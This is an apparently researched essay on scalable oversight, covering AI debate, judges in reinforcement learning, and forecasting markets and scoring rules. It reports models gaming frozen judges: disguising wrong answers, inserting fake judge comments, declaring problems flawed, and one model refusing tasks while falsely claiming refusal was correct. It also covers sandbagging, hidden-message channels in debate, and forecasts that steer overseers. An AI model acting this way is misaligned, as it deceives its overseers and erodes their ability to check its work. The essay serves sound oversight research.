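Even if the judge always reaches the right verdict, a true claim usually has many true arguments for it, and a debater that can win with any of them can choose among them for its own reasons. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The debater can prove that it is by choosing evidence that also points to neglected maintenance as the cause.

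Suppose the bridge has ten real defects, five caused by poor maintenance and five by bad design, and any three are enough to prove it unsafe. If the debater mentions three maintenance defects, the judge correctly concludes that the bridge is unsafe. But a judge who mistakes the debater's choice for a random sample will also conclude that maintenance was mostly to blame, because three defects picked at random would all be maintenance defects only one time in twelve.

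Holland and colleagues model such a debater as maximising

Φ + λΨ,

where Φ measures success at the assigned task, Ψ measures success at some other, hidden aim, and λ is the weight the debater gives to that aim. The debater must also keep Φ above an acceptable level. If several strategies win equally often, even a tiny λ determines which one it uses. An equilibrium guarantee about verdicts does not exclude this, because the debater never has to accept a lower chance of winning.

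They then work out how much a debater can manipulate the version of doubly-efficient debate for judges whose answers vary. The prover and the challenger both estimate the probability at each step by sampling, so the protocol has to tolerate small differences between their estimates. A prover with a hidden message can therefore shift every estimate by a small amount Δ, up for one message and down for the other.

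The tolerance depends on K, a measure of how strongly small errors in the steps can affect the final result. If Δ is below 1/(16d), where d is 150K rounded up, the prover's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the computation's own probability of accepting the claim. Meanwhile, over T rounds, the information that the judge's view of the debate contains about the hidden message grows at least in proportion to

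h × min(1, Δ²T),

where h is the judge's initial uncertainty about the message, in bits. For K = 1, a shift must stay below 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points. At that size, Δ²T reaches 1 after about 5.8 million rounds. A shift ten times smaller would take a hundred times as long. The channel is slow, but nothing in the original protocol closes it.

As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let the challenger also dispute the prover's average deviation over the last W rounds. Averaging tends to cancel random errors but not a persistent shift. A prover that shifts its figures by 1/(d√W) or more then wins at most one time in 150, while an honest prover with a true claim still wins at least three times in five. The new limit is stricter than the old one once W exceeds 256. With K = 1 and W = 10,000, it is 1/15,000, and Δ²T takes 225 million rounds to reach 1. A longer window narrows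 the channel further but gives the judge more to check.

These theorems measure how much information a debate conveys, but conveying information isn't always harmful, and an explanation of why a bridge is unsafe might be welcome. Holland and colleagues mention that one could instead measure how close the judge's beliefs come to those the debater wants, but they do not analyse this. Their remedy also works only on persistent shifts in numerical reports, so it does not correct for omissions. A debater who mentions only three of a bridge's ten defects has reported nothing inaccurate, and its opponent, who is arguing that the bridge is safe, has no reason to mention the other seven.

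## What debaters learn when trained against a fixed judge

A protocol that works with debaters who have never studied the judge may fail once training has fitted them to that judge's habits. In reinforcement learning, a model's answers earn rewards, and training makes the better-rewarded answers more probable. If the reward is a judge's verdict, the model gradually moves towards whatever that judge rewards most.

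### Training as a search for the best response

The judge in most of these experiments is frozen, meaning that it is an AI model whose own weights do not change during training. Let J(a) be the probability that the judge accepts answer a to some question. Training pushes a model that works alone towards the answers with the highest J, and correctness matters only as far as it affects J. If a critic sees the answer and replies with a critique c before the judge decides, the answerer and the critic play a zero-sum game with the solution

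max over a of [ min over c of J(a, c) ].

Training moves both debaters towards best responses to each other and to the actual judge, including its errors. The trained debaters resemble agents that can predict the judge, although they adapt to it through trial and error and may never reason about it. If the equilibrium argument for debate holds, the answers that win these debates should be mostly correct. Researchers can test this on questions whose answers they know but keep out of training.

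The approximation is imperfect because training finds only strategies the model tries, and each debater faces an opponent that is also changing.

Suppose that a share A of the answers is right, and that the judge accepts a share R of the right answers and a share W of the wrong ones. The judge's overall acceptance rate is then

A × R + (1 − A) × W.

A model can increase this rate by getting more answers right or by making its wrong answers more convincing, which raises W. Replacing a wrong answer with a right one gains the model R − W on average. This difference is the model's incentive to be right, and it shrinks as the model learns to disguise its mistakes.

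### Answerers without an opponent

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, answer school mathematics problems and judge its own answers without an answer key. Zhou then trained the model to favour the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. Zhou suppressed the model's step-by-step reasoning, which kept its accuracy low and left many wrong answers that training could make more convincing. After training, the acceptance rate on 1,319 test problems rose from 72% to 94%, but only about 20% of the answers were correct, the same as before.

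In one of the three runs, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted rose from 65% to 91%, and R − W fell from 31 percentage points to 6. The new mistakes were shorter on average than the old ones and cleanly structured, with no padding or odd formatting, but their arithmetic was wrong. When Zhou instead rewarded matches with the answer key, using the same algorithm and data, accuracy rose by 3 points and the judge did not become more lenient. This suggests that the judge's rewards caused the problem, rather than the training method.

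Other judges accepted many of the same mistakes, even though the model had not trained against them.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the judge used in training | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma unanimously | 44% | 55% |

When Zhou used unanimous approval from all three judge families as the reward, the share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%. Combining the judges offered little protection because they missed many of the same errors.

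The gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the model's accuracy cannot exceed the model's error rate. If 10% of answers are wrong, for example, the gap can be at most 10 points. When Qwen models were allowed to reason step by step, they got between 76% and 88% of problems right, and the gap was only 9 to 13 points. Training also does not always expose the judge's weaknesses. When Zhou used Gemma-3-12B as both answerer and judge, only three of five runs showed a rise in acceptance with no gain in accuracy.

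### Judges that reason before they decide

A natural remedy is a better judge. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested this on general instructions with no answer key, such as requests for essays. They used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the reference judge and trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9. They then trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters to score well with the smaller judges, and used the reference judge to score the results.

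Small judges that gave a score immediately failed at every size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Their own scores rose towards the maximum while the reference judge's scores eventually fell. Using a larger judge raised the peak in the reference judge's scores and delayed the fall, but did not prevent it.

Judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters that reasoned before scoring seemed to solve the problem, because the reference judge's scores kept rising too. But Liu and colleagues read the outputs of one high-scoring model and found that it had stopped doing the tasks. Across the 100 examples they inspected, it consistently refused the task and falsely claimed that refusing was correct. The reference judge still gave such outputs high scores after they rewrote its instructions to target the trick. On a separate benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, this model's creative writing was preferred to that of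 a stronger model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, about 90% of the time.

Ordinary tests of the judges did not predict how models trained against them would turn out. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the reference judge, the 14-billion-parameter judge that scored immediately reached 88, and the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge reached 86. Another reasoning judge of that size, trained without the reference judge's written reasoning, reached 85, but models trained against this last judge did not impress the reference judge. Learning from the written reasoning may also have copied the reference judge's weaknesses, so that a model that learned to fool the trained judge could fool the reference judge too.

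Zhou found that a judge told to recompute the answer for itself still accepted 72% of wrong answers. When the judge had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's, it accepted only 1.2%, even though it could see the model's answer throughout. In a stricter version, the judge solved each problem without seeing the model's answer, which was accepted only if it matched the judge's. When this version was used as the training reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers in the audits.

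A judge who solves the problem independently accepts a wrong answer only after making the same mistake, so the false acceptance rate cannot exceed the judge's own error rate, which was 7% here. The method's main limitation is that it depends on the judge's ability to solve the problem, and overseers often need help with problems they cannot solve. On programming problems, writing a solution first made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge slightly easier to fool, since most of its own solutions were wrong, but made an 8-billion-parameter judge harder to fool. The strict version also requires answers that can be matched exactly, which rules out most essays and research plans.

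### Adding a trained critic

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) reported an early positive result for debate training in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to debate questions about short stories. The judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, could see the stories only through the debaters' quotations. Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, while training a single advocate to persuade the same judge brought no improvement.

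Letting the debaters respond to each other contributed little to this. Across all stages of training, judges were right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% of the time after reading arguments for both sides from advocates who had not seen each other's arguments. The researchers assigned each debater an answer to defend, so the experiment measured whether judges picked the right side, not whether training made a model's own answers more accurate.

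Researchers at Google DeepMind tested the latter in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback). They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems similar to those in a selective American mathematics competition. The frozen judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 67% of the test problems on its own. The answerer started slightly below that level but soon overtook the judge, as a future AI system might overtake its overseer.

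One model played both the answerer and the critic, with different instructions. The critic saw the answerer's solution but not its private reasoning, and wrote a critique. The researchers sampled the judge eight times for each debate and rewarded each side with its share of the verdicts, so if six favoured the answerer, it received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. They compared this with two other training set-ups, one in which the judge assessed the solution without a critique and one that rewarded matching the true answer.

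| Training reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with true answers, a gain of two points. This result comes from three runs without a critic, four with one, and one with true answers. The researchers calculated a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but noted that this figure is overconfident because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent.

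After the peak, accuracy levelled off when there was a critic but declined when there wasn't, even as the judge's approval kept rising. The researchers could identify the peak because they had the true answers. An overseer without them would not know when to stop training and could easily train the model well past its peak.

The researchers also tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely the judge's verdicts follow the truth. It is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. Accuracy can be misleading, because a judge who accepts every answer is right 75% of the time if 75% of the answers are right. The coefficient fell steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one.

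Without a critic, the answerer also learned to write in an authoritative tone, declare problems flawed and insert comments that seemed to come from the judge or the critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. With a critic, the answerer still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed, but it did not develop the same hacking behaviour.

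To see whether the debaters had stopped learning, the researchers matched versions of each debater against slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent. After about 40% of training, neither side was improving consistently and there was no clear cycling, as expected near a local equilibrium. But the opponents were all from the same run, no more than 5% of training apart, and the test could not reveal a winning strategy that neither side had discovered.

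### How an opponent creates new ways to hack the judge

In preliminary runs for *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which had no length limit, the critic began writing much longer critiques and soon won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's bias towards length. The team reported in a post about the paper that accuracy then collapsed. The main results depend on limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalising the critic for exceeding the limit. Even under these limits, the critic used bold type and capital letters, and demanded that the judge find the solution catastrophically wrong.

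The critic's position in the game helps explain this. It speaks second and can fit its critique to a particular solution, while the answerer has to write a solution that will withstand any critique. The critic also gets a higher reward whenever the judge rejects a solution, even a correct one. A critic instructed to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions often did so early in training, but by the end it rarely conceded and behaved the same way as a critic instructed to attack.

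In this version of debate, honesty therefore cannot be the best response for both sides. If the solution is correct, an honest critic does worse than any critic who can mislead the judge. The DeepMind team accepts this because only the answerer's first solution is used after training. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues a case regardless of its merits, and care whether the critic's behaviour gives the answerer an incentive to be correct.

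A critic can strengthen or weaken the reason to answer correctly. Suppose that without a critic, the judge accepts 95% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones. A critic who points out real flaws lowers these rates to 90% and 25%. The critic then finds a trick that makes the judge reject four out of five of the answers it would still have accepted, right or wrong. The rates fall to 18% and 5%.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Incentive to be right |
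|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 95% | 70% | 25 points |
| Critic points out real flaws | 90% | 25% | 65 points |
| Critic also uses the trick | 18% | 5% | 13 points |

The opponent gains by exposing disguised mistakes, which removes many of the answerer's opportunities to fool the judge. But the judge must also read the opponent's text, and the opponent gains from a different set of errors, those in which the judge rejects a correct answer. If the opponent could cause these errors every time, the judge would reject every answer and the answerer would gain nothing by being right.

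The third row also explains how answers can improve while the judge's verdicts get worse. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* contrasts its findings with a concurrent experiment on easier mathematics problems, in which Qwen3-30B-A3B played both sides in front of a weaker judge. The proposed solutions became more accurate during training, but the critic learned to make harsh, unfounded attacks and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. As long as the judge rejects wrong solutions even more often than right ones, the answerer still has a reason to improve, but the verdicts become useless for deciding whether to accept a particular solution.

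That experiment limited each model's visible and private reasoning because the model had already mastered most of the problems. The DeepMind researchers think their harder problems made the test more realistic. The two experiments also differed in the models, the judge and the critic's length limit, so they do not show which difference kept the DeepMind judge reliable for longer.

A rebuttal can help against a dishonest critic. To test this, the DeepMind researchers weakened their judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic then relied mostly on bluffs, including invented quotations from the solution. Letting the answerer reply kept the judge reliable for longer and brought accuracy close to that of the normal judge with no rebuttal. But the answerer used its second turn to make accusations and emphatic claims of its own. With the normal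 judge, a rebuttal brought no further benefit.

Convincing this judge of the truth was surprisingly hard. In a separate test, the researchers trained only the critic, using the true answers to set its reward, and it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. When they instead rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, it improved slowly, perhaps because the judge was inconsistent or did not easily change its verdict. The original case for debate assumes that refuting a lie is easier than telling one, and a judge that does not respond to good refutations undermines that assumption.

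Models may also learn to exploit a judge's errors more easily than they learn mathematics. A model trained on true answers did much better on its training problems than on new ones, while models trained on the judge's verdicts earned similar rewards on both. With only a fifth of the training problems, the difference was even larger. The researchers suggest that a weakness in the judge may work across all problems, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a model that can fool the judge on a few problems might learn from them to fool it on all problems.

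The incentive to be right can still override contrary instructions. When the researchers told the answerer to give wrong answers, training led it to ignore the instruction, and its peak accuracy was close to normal. Brown, Kirch and colleagues studied models set up to underperform on chosen topics, and found that recovery was slower with weaker judges in one experiment and with longer debates in another.

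### Selecting answers instead of training on them

Training runs are expensive, so Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used best-of-n selection as a cheaper stand-in. A model produces several answers and the judge's favourite is kept, which favours whatever the judge likes without changing the model. If a pool contains N answers ranked from worst (1) to best (N), and n random draws are made with replacement, the answer ranked r is chosen with probability

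(r/N)^n − ((r − 1)/N)^n.

With 50 answers and 10 draws, the judge's favourite has an 18% chance of being selected, compared with 2% if one answer is picked at random. The same formula applies to the critic, with the ranking reversed so that the most damaging critiques come first. Researchers can therefore vary the pressure on the answerer and the critic separately, which is hard to do in training.

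The group generated 50 answers to each question, 50 critiques of each answer and 20 rebuttals of each critique, mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Weaker models judged the debates. The 28 questions covered programming, visual puzzles and proofs in the formal language Lean. On the programming questions, selecting answers without a critic made them more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critic reversed the decline in accuracy, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. On the puzzles, selection raised accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic. On the Lean proofs, a critic helped but a rebuttal made the results worse, and giving the answerer more room to think worked better than debate.

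Selecting the most damaging critiques made almost no difference on average compared with using ordinary ones. A follow-up analysis suggested that extra critiques helped mainly by averaging out noise in the judge's scores. The effect of selection varied by programming question, however. On one, the judge gave a wrong program a 59% chance of being right after a weak critique, and almost no chance after a critique that identified a specific input on which the program failed. On another, even the best critiques contained no such counterexample, and selecting for persuasive ones reduced accuracy. The benefit of a more persuasive critic may depend on whether it can find the flaw.

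The DeepMind researchers, by contrast, found in preliminary runs that debate with a frozen critic, one that does not learn, did no better than training with no critic. A frozen critic and a frozen judge together amount to another fixed judge, and with enough training the answerer can learn what both miss. Choosing the best of 20 answers may apply too little optimization pressure to expose this weakness.

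Selection also works on one question at a time, so it cannot teach a model a trick it can use on every question. Arcadia Alignment's debaters had no private reasoning, so critics sometimes raised several false objections before reaching a real one. The group considers its results inconclusive on whether training the critic is worthwhile, and suggests the answer may depend on harder questions or stronger pressure on the answerer.

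Zhou's selection experiment shows how quickly a judge's favourites can become misleading without an opponent. When the judge's favourite was chosen from 16 programs instead of 1, the share of chosen programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%, but the gap between that share and the judge's approval grew from 20 points to 59.

### A debate game that the models did not learn

Prover-estimator debate replaces the critic with an estimator that gives probabilities for parts of an argument. It has a stronger theoretical case than these simpler games. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train it on questions about passages several thousand words long. The prover and the estimator both started from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and more capable models served as the oracle that checked the final sub-claims.

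The estimator learned from the oracle's verdicts after every round, and its penalty was the squared difference between its probability and the truth. The prover learned by reinforcement after every fifth round. Over 100 rounds, neither improved steadily. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. The prover's arguments often drifted away from the claim they were meant to support. In a sample debate from a larger model, the estimator gave probabilities close to 50% throughout.

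Guan and Hou conclude that the cause is structural, not just a lack of scale, because a game can have good equilibrium incentives that training cannot follow. Their concern is reasonable because, even in theory, an honest prover's guaranteed payoff shrinks rapidly as the argument gets deeper, and such a small reward is easily lost in noise.

But the experiment is weak evidence for the paper's conclusion. The prover's outputs barely moved away from the original model's, judging by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The prover received at most 20 updates in 100 rounds, and the training method also penalised it for changing. A player that has hardly changed has not settled into an equilibrium, good or bad, so its behaviour cannot show what a successful learner would do. The paper describes agents exploiting the estimator's weaknesses, but its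 measurements are more consistent with a failure to learn.

That failure is unsurprising given the training set-up. A model with 1 billion parameters may be unable to break down a question about a long passage coherently, whatever its incentives. The oracle's verdicts were noisy, the debates were shallow, and nothing directly rewarded the prover for keeping its sub-claims relevant. Guan and Hou saw similar results with models of 3 and 8 billion parameters, but the larger run lasted only 120 rounds. They acknowledge most of these limitations and say that their results do not refute the protocol. In further work, they plan to start by making the verdicts more reliable and training the estimator before the two players meet.

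### What restrained the exploitation

In the experiments where a model clearly learned or selected for what its judge liked, which side exploited the judge depended mostly on who could influence the judge without a reply from the other side.

| Experiment | Who exploited the judge | Which errors | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou | Answerer | Accepting plausible mistakes | Judge commits to its own answer first |
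| Liu and colleagues | Answerer | Believing false claims about the task | Larger judges, but only for a time |
| *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, no critic | Answerer | Trusting authority and impersonation | A trained critic |
| *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, with critic | Critic | Favouring length and emphasis | Word limits, and a rebuttal for the weakened judge |
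| Arcadia Alignment, programming | Answerer | Overrating wrong programs | A critic and a rebuttal |

A word limit is a less reliable safeguard than an opponent. The DeepMind researchers set the limit after seeing the critic win by writing more, but it doesn't stop the critic from exploiting the judge's other weaknesses within 150 words. It also prevents an honest critic from fully explaining a subtle mistake. An opponent can respond to new tricks as they appear, provided it keeps learning and can explain what is wrong in terms the judge understands.

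Designers can easily notice a critic that wins almost every debate, even without knowing any true answers. But if both sides learn to fool the judge equally well, their win rates can look balanced. The researchers could detect a decline in the judge's reliability because they used mathematics and programming problems, which have checkable answers. They have not yet shown that debate training works on tasks where an overseer can't check the answers, such as research plans or value judgements.

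## Checking markets and scoring rules used for oversight

Debate rewards an AI for winning an argument in front of a judge, while markets and scoring rules reward it for accurate forecasts, either of events or of what an overseer will end up believing. Even an AI rewarded only for accuracy may have a reason to mislead overseers, because they act on its forecasts. If it can predict how they will act, it may find it easier to steer them toward a predictable outcome than to forecast what would otherwise happen.

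The evidence so far comes from theory and small experiments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier AI lab using scalable oversight protocols in production. These protocols are methods for supervising systems that may outperform their overseers.

### Why a proper scoring rule rewards honesty

A scoring rule turns a probability forecast and the eventual outcome into a score. The Brier score, also called the quadratic score, is the squared difference between the forecast p and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. It is a penalty, so lower is better. If the forecaster believes the event has probability q, the expected penalty is

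q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecast affects only the first term on the right, which is smallest when p equals q, so the forecaster does best by reporting its true belief. A rule is proper if no report has a better expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, is also strictly proper. A flat fee is proper but not strictly proper, because it gives the forecaster no reason to be accurate.

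This guarantee needs no assumption about how anyone else reasons, but it does assume that the forecast doesn't change q. According to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), most work on scoring rules makes this assumption, and a 1956 paper by McCarthy stated it explicitly. If a forecast can change q, the second term matters. It is a penalty for uncertainty, highest when q is 50% and zero when the outcome is certain, so the forecaster gains by making the outcome more certain.

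### Forecasts that change their own outcome

Suppose an AI forecasts whether a research project will fail, and managers move staff away from projects with bad forecasts. If the AI reports p, the chance of failure becomes 0.2 + 0.5p. A report of 40% is self-consistent, because the chance of failure is then 40%, and its expected Brier penalty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. But the expected penalty for any report p is 0.2 + 0.1p, so the AI does best by reporting 0%, after which the project fails 20% of the time. Compared with the honest report of 40%, inaccuracy adds 0.04 to the expected penalty, but the lower uncertainty of the outcome reduces it by 0.08.

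Managers might welcome a forecast that makes failure less likely, but the AI's best-scoring report can also make failure more likely. If the chance of failure were 0.3 + 0.5p, where p is the reported chance, the self-consistent report would be 60% and the best-scoring one would be 100%, which would raise the chance of failure to 80%. The AI pushes the project towards whichever outcome is easier to make predictable, and has no preference for success or failure.

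The distortion grows quickly with the forecaster's influence. In every row of this table, the self-consistent report is 40%.

| Change in the event's probability per point of forecast | Best report | Event's actual probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 38.8% | 39.9% |
| 0.3 | 32.5% | 37.8% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 20% |

If f(p) is the event's probability after a report of p, and f′(p) is the rate at which it changes with the report, then any best report strictly between 0% and 100% satisfies

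p − f(p) = f′(p) × (p − 1/2).

The error is therefore the forecaster's influence, f′, multiplied by the report's distance from 50%. When a higher forecast makes the event more likely, the report is too extreme. When overseers take precautions against predicted failures, f′ is negative and the report is too close to 50%. For example, if the chance of failure is 0.6 − 0.5p, the AI reports 42.5% and the project fails 38.8% of the time.

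Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, proved that this problem affects every strictly proper scoring rule. Under fairly mild assumptions about how outcomes depend on forecasts, the best report is almost never self-consistent, except possibly where it gives some outcome a probability of zero. They also proved limits on the error for a yes-or-no event under the Brier score. If the event's probability moves by at most L points per point of forecast, the best report is within L/2 of the event's actual probability and, if L is below 1, within L/(2(1 − L)) of the self-consistent report. At L = 0.5, these limits are 25 and 50 percentage points, compared with errors of 20 and 40 in the first example. If the chance of failure is 0.25 + 0.5p, where p is the reported probability, every report has the same expected penalty.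 The AI then does as well by reporting 0%, which reaches both limits, as by reporting the self-consistent 50%.

A better scoring rule can reduce the error for yes-or-no events. Let G(p) be the expected score of an honest forecaster who believes p and cannot influence the event. In general, the error is f′(p) × G′(p)/G″(p), and if G′(p) is proportional to e^(Kp), this is just f′(p)/K. A large enough K makes the error as small as the designer likes. But to keep the error to one percentage point when L is 0.5, K must be 50, and a small misreport then lowers the forecaster's expected score about 4,200 times as much near 67% as near 50%. An AI trained on such a rule would have little reason to be accurate over much of the range. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that any rule with a similarly tight guarantee has exponentially uneven penalties for misreporting, and that with three or more outcomes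 no rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

Self-consistency is also a weak standard. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and depositors react to the forecast. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent. The 10% and 90% forecasts have the same expected Brier penalty, 0.09, so an AI scored only on accuracy has no reason to prefer the one that makes a run unlikely.

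Designers can instead stop the forecaster from optimising its influence by training it on the outcomes of earlier forecasts and treating those outcomes as fixed. In the first example, a forecaster that starts at 0% sees failures 20% of the time and moves to 20%, then to 30%, 35% and 37.5%, approaching 40%. Oesterheld and colleagues also showed that a prediction market comes close to a self-consistent forecast at equilibrium if each trader has little weight, because no trader can gain much by moving the outcome. However, copies of one AI model that all trade alike could have the influence of a single large trader. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, added audits to the model and constructed a simple class of scoring rules that discourages manipulation.

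### A market in what a person will believe

Many questions put to an AI have no outcome that anyone can observe later. Evan Hubinger's 2020 proposal, *AI safety via market making*, replaces the outcome with a person's considered opinion. For a yes-or-no question, it works as follows:

1. One model, the predictor, forecasts how likely the person will think "yes" is after hearing the arguments.
2. A second model, the trader, offers an argument meant to make the person's opinion differ as much as possible from that forecast.
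3. The predictor sees the argument and forecasts again. The exchange continues until the forecast settles or reaches a set number of rounds.
4. The person reads the arguments and gives a final probability.
5. Training rewards the predictor for forecasts close to that probability, and the trader for each change in the predictor's forecast.

After training, the designer discards the trader and questions only the predictor. The predictor is like a market maker who posts a price, and the trader is like someone who can bet on an event and then influence it. The trader profits unless the price already accounts for that influence. At equilibrium, the predictor has accounted for every argument, so nothing the trader says can change the forecast.

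Suppose a person gives some event a 10% chance. One true but misleading fact would raise their estimate to 40%, and further context would then lower it to 20%. A well-trained predictor outputs 20% from the start. The trader earns nothing by revealing the misleading fact, because the prediction already accounts for the context that would follow.

Hubinger's argument requires both models to be myopic, meaning that each optimizes only its reward at the current step. Otherwise the trader might release information in small pieces to earn more in total. The predictor could also have the same incentive as the AI that forecast project failures. If its forecasts influence the person, it gains by steering the person towards opinions that are easy to predict.

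Even with myopic models, the stable forecast is what the person can be persuaded to believe, which may not be true. One critic of the proposal gave the example of a person who estimates how many coins landed heads but can look at only one at a time. Suppose 80 of 100 coins are heads, there is time for ten arguments that each reveal one coin, and the person counts every unseen coin as half a head. The person's final estimate will be between 45 and 55. A predictor that can see all 100 coins must therefore answer in that range to score well, even though the correct answer is 80.

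The same critic pointed out that a debate judge only has to recognise which side argued better, whereas here the person has to reach the right conclusion from the arguments shown. In the complexity analogy used for debate, this reduces the guarantee from PSPACE to NP. Hubinger replied that the trader could quote the predictor's answers to simpler questions. In Demski's example of the long sum, the person could then add the predictor's totals for the two halves of the list. This works if every answer rests on simpler ones, but otherwise wrong answers can support each other. For example, the predictor might give both 2 + 5 = 8 and 8 − 5 = 2, each justified by the other. If the equations were too long for the person to check directly, both errors could be stable.

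There may also be no stable forecast if the trader can always say something that changes the person's mind again.

Hubinger acknowledged that the person might find false arguments more convincing than true ones even at equilibrium. The main defence is cross-examination. Each argument comes with a saved copy of the trader that produced it, and the trader can question and inspect that copy in later rounds. Exposing a lie moves the forecast and earns a reward, which should remove the incentive to lie. This is a reasonable defence against statements the trader knows to be false, provided inspection can find them and the person accepts the correction. It is less effective against true statements that the person reliably misreads. If no correction changes the person's mind, the predictor maximises its score by forecasting the mistaken belief, so training rewards it for knowing the person's blind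 spots.

*From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) tested the exchange of forecasts and arguments on questions with known answers. In each test, one model played both roles, without further training and with no human involved. Compared with the models' first answers, accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, rose by an average of 6.1 points for Qwen models, 5.0 for Llama models and 2.7 for GPT models. On the other four tests, the Qwen models gained 6 to 10 points on average, while the Llama and GPT models gained less than 2 or lost accuracy. One model, gpt-oss-20b, did worse on four of the five tests.

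These gains show that some models improve their answers when they argue with themselves, but they provide little evidence about equilibrium. Gho and colleagues counted a forecast as settled once its last three values were within 20 points of each other, so a forecast that went from 40% to 50% to 60% would count as settled even though it moved from below 50% to above it. They also assumed that both roles acted in good faith and did not test a deceptive trader.

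### Paying for information that survives a rebuttal

A simpler scheme would pay an AI for each piece of information according to how useful the overseer finds it. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, explain why this discourages the AI from adding context. Their example uses the same probabilities as the one above about a misleading fact and its context. An overseer who sees only the fact expects it to improve the forecast's logarithmic score by 0.31, while one who sees both expects an improvement of only 0.04. The AI therefore earns more by leaving the context out, even though the resulting forecast of 40% is in fact worse than the original 10% by 0.05.

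The proposed remedy generalises market making to tasks other than yes-or-no forecasts. Copies of the AI take turns adding information until none expects to gain by adding more. After they stop, the overseer uses everything they have revealed to work out how much each contribution improved the decision. In the example, the first copy now loses 0.05 if it gives only the misleading fact, and the second gains 0.09 by supplying the context. The first copy does better by giving both the fact and the context at once, which gains it 0.04. The number of copies has to be open-ended, because a fixed group could collude to maximise its total reward.

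The solution concept is subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each copy's strategy is a best response at every point the exchange could reach. At equilibrium, the first copy gives information that no later copy can profitably add to, and the others stay silent. This is not always the best information. Suppose the AI knows a fact that would lead the overseer to the right decision, but a low-cost rebuttal would reverse that decision. Fully answering the rebuttal would cost 100, far more than the decision is worth. The first copy withholds the fact because it expects the rebuttal and knows that no copy will bear the cost of answering it. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to prove that the resulting loss never exceeds the cost of defending the truth, but have not yet done so.

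The analysis also assumes that the overseer draws the correct conclusion from everything the copies reveal. An AI that can predict a real overseer's mistakes can give information that still looks valuable at the end and that no copy can successfully rebut.

### Choosing the action with the best forecast

Overseers often want forecasts to help them choose between actions. In 1999, Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, in which traders forecast the result of each possible action, the decision-maker chooses one, and the market cancels the bets on the others. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 that always choosing the best-rated action gives forecasters a reason to lie. According to *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets*, traders can manipulate the cancelled markets at no cost.

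*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which a company will invest in either solar or wind energy, whichever seems more likely to make a profit. The market's current forecast is a two-thirds chance of profit for solar and a two-fifths chance for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but believes solar has only a one-third chance. The market pays traders for how much they improve on the previous forecast, measured by the quadratic score.

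If the trader is honest, the company chooses wind. The market then cancels the bets on solar, and the trader earns nothing because an honest trader leaves the wind forecast unchanged. If the trader corrects the solar forecast but also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar. The market cancels the bets on wind, including the lie, and the trader earns an average of 2/9 for the correction. The trader profits by predicting the company's reaction, and the company ends up with the worse investment.

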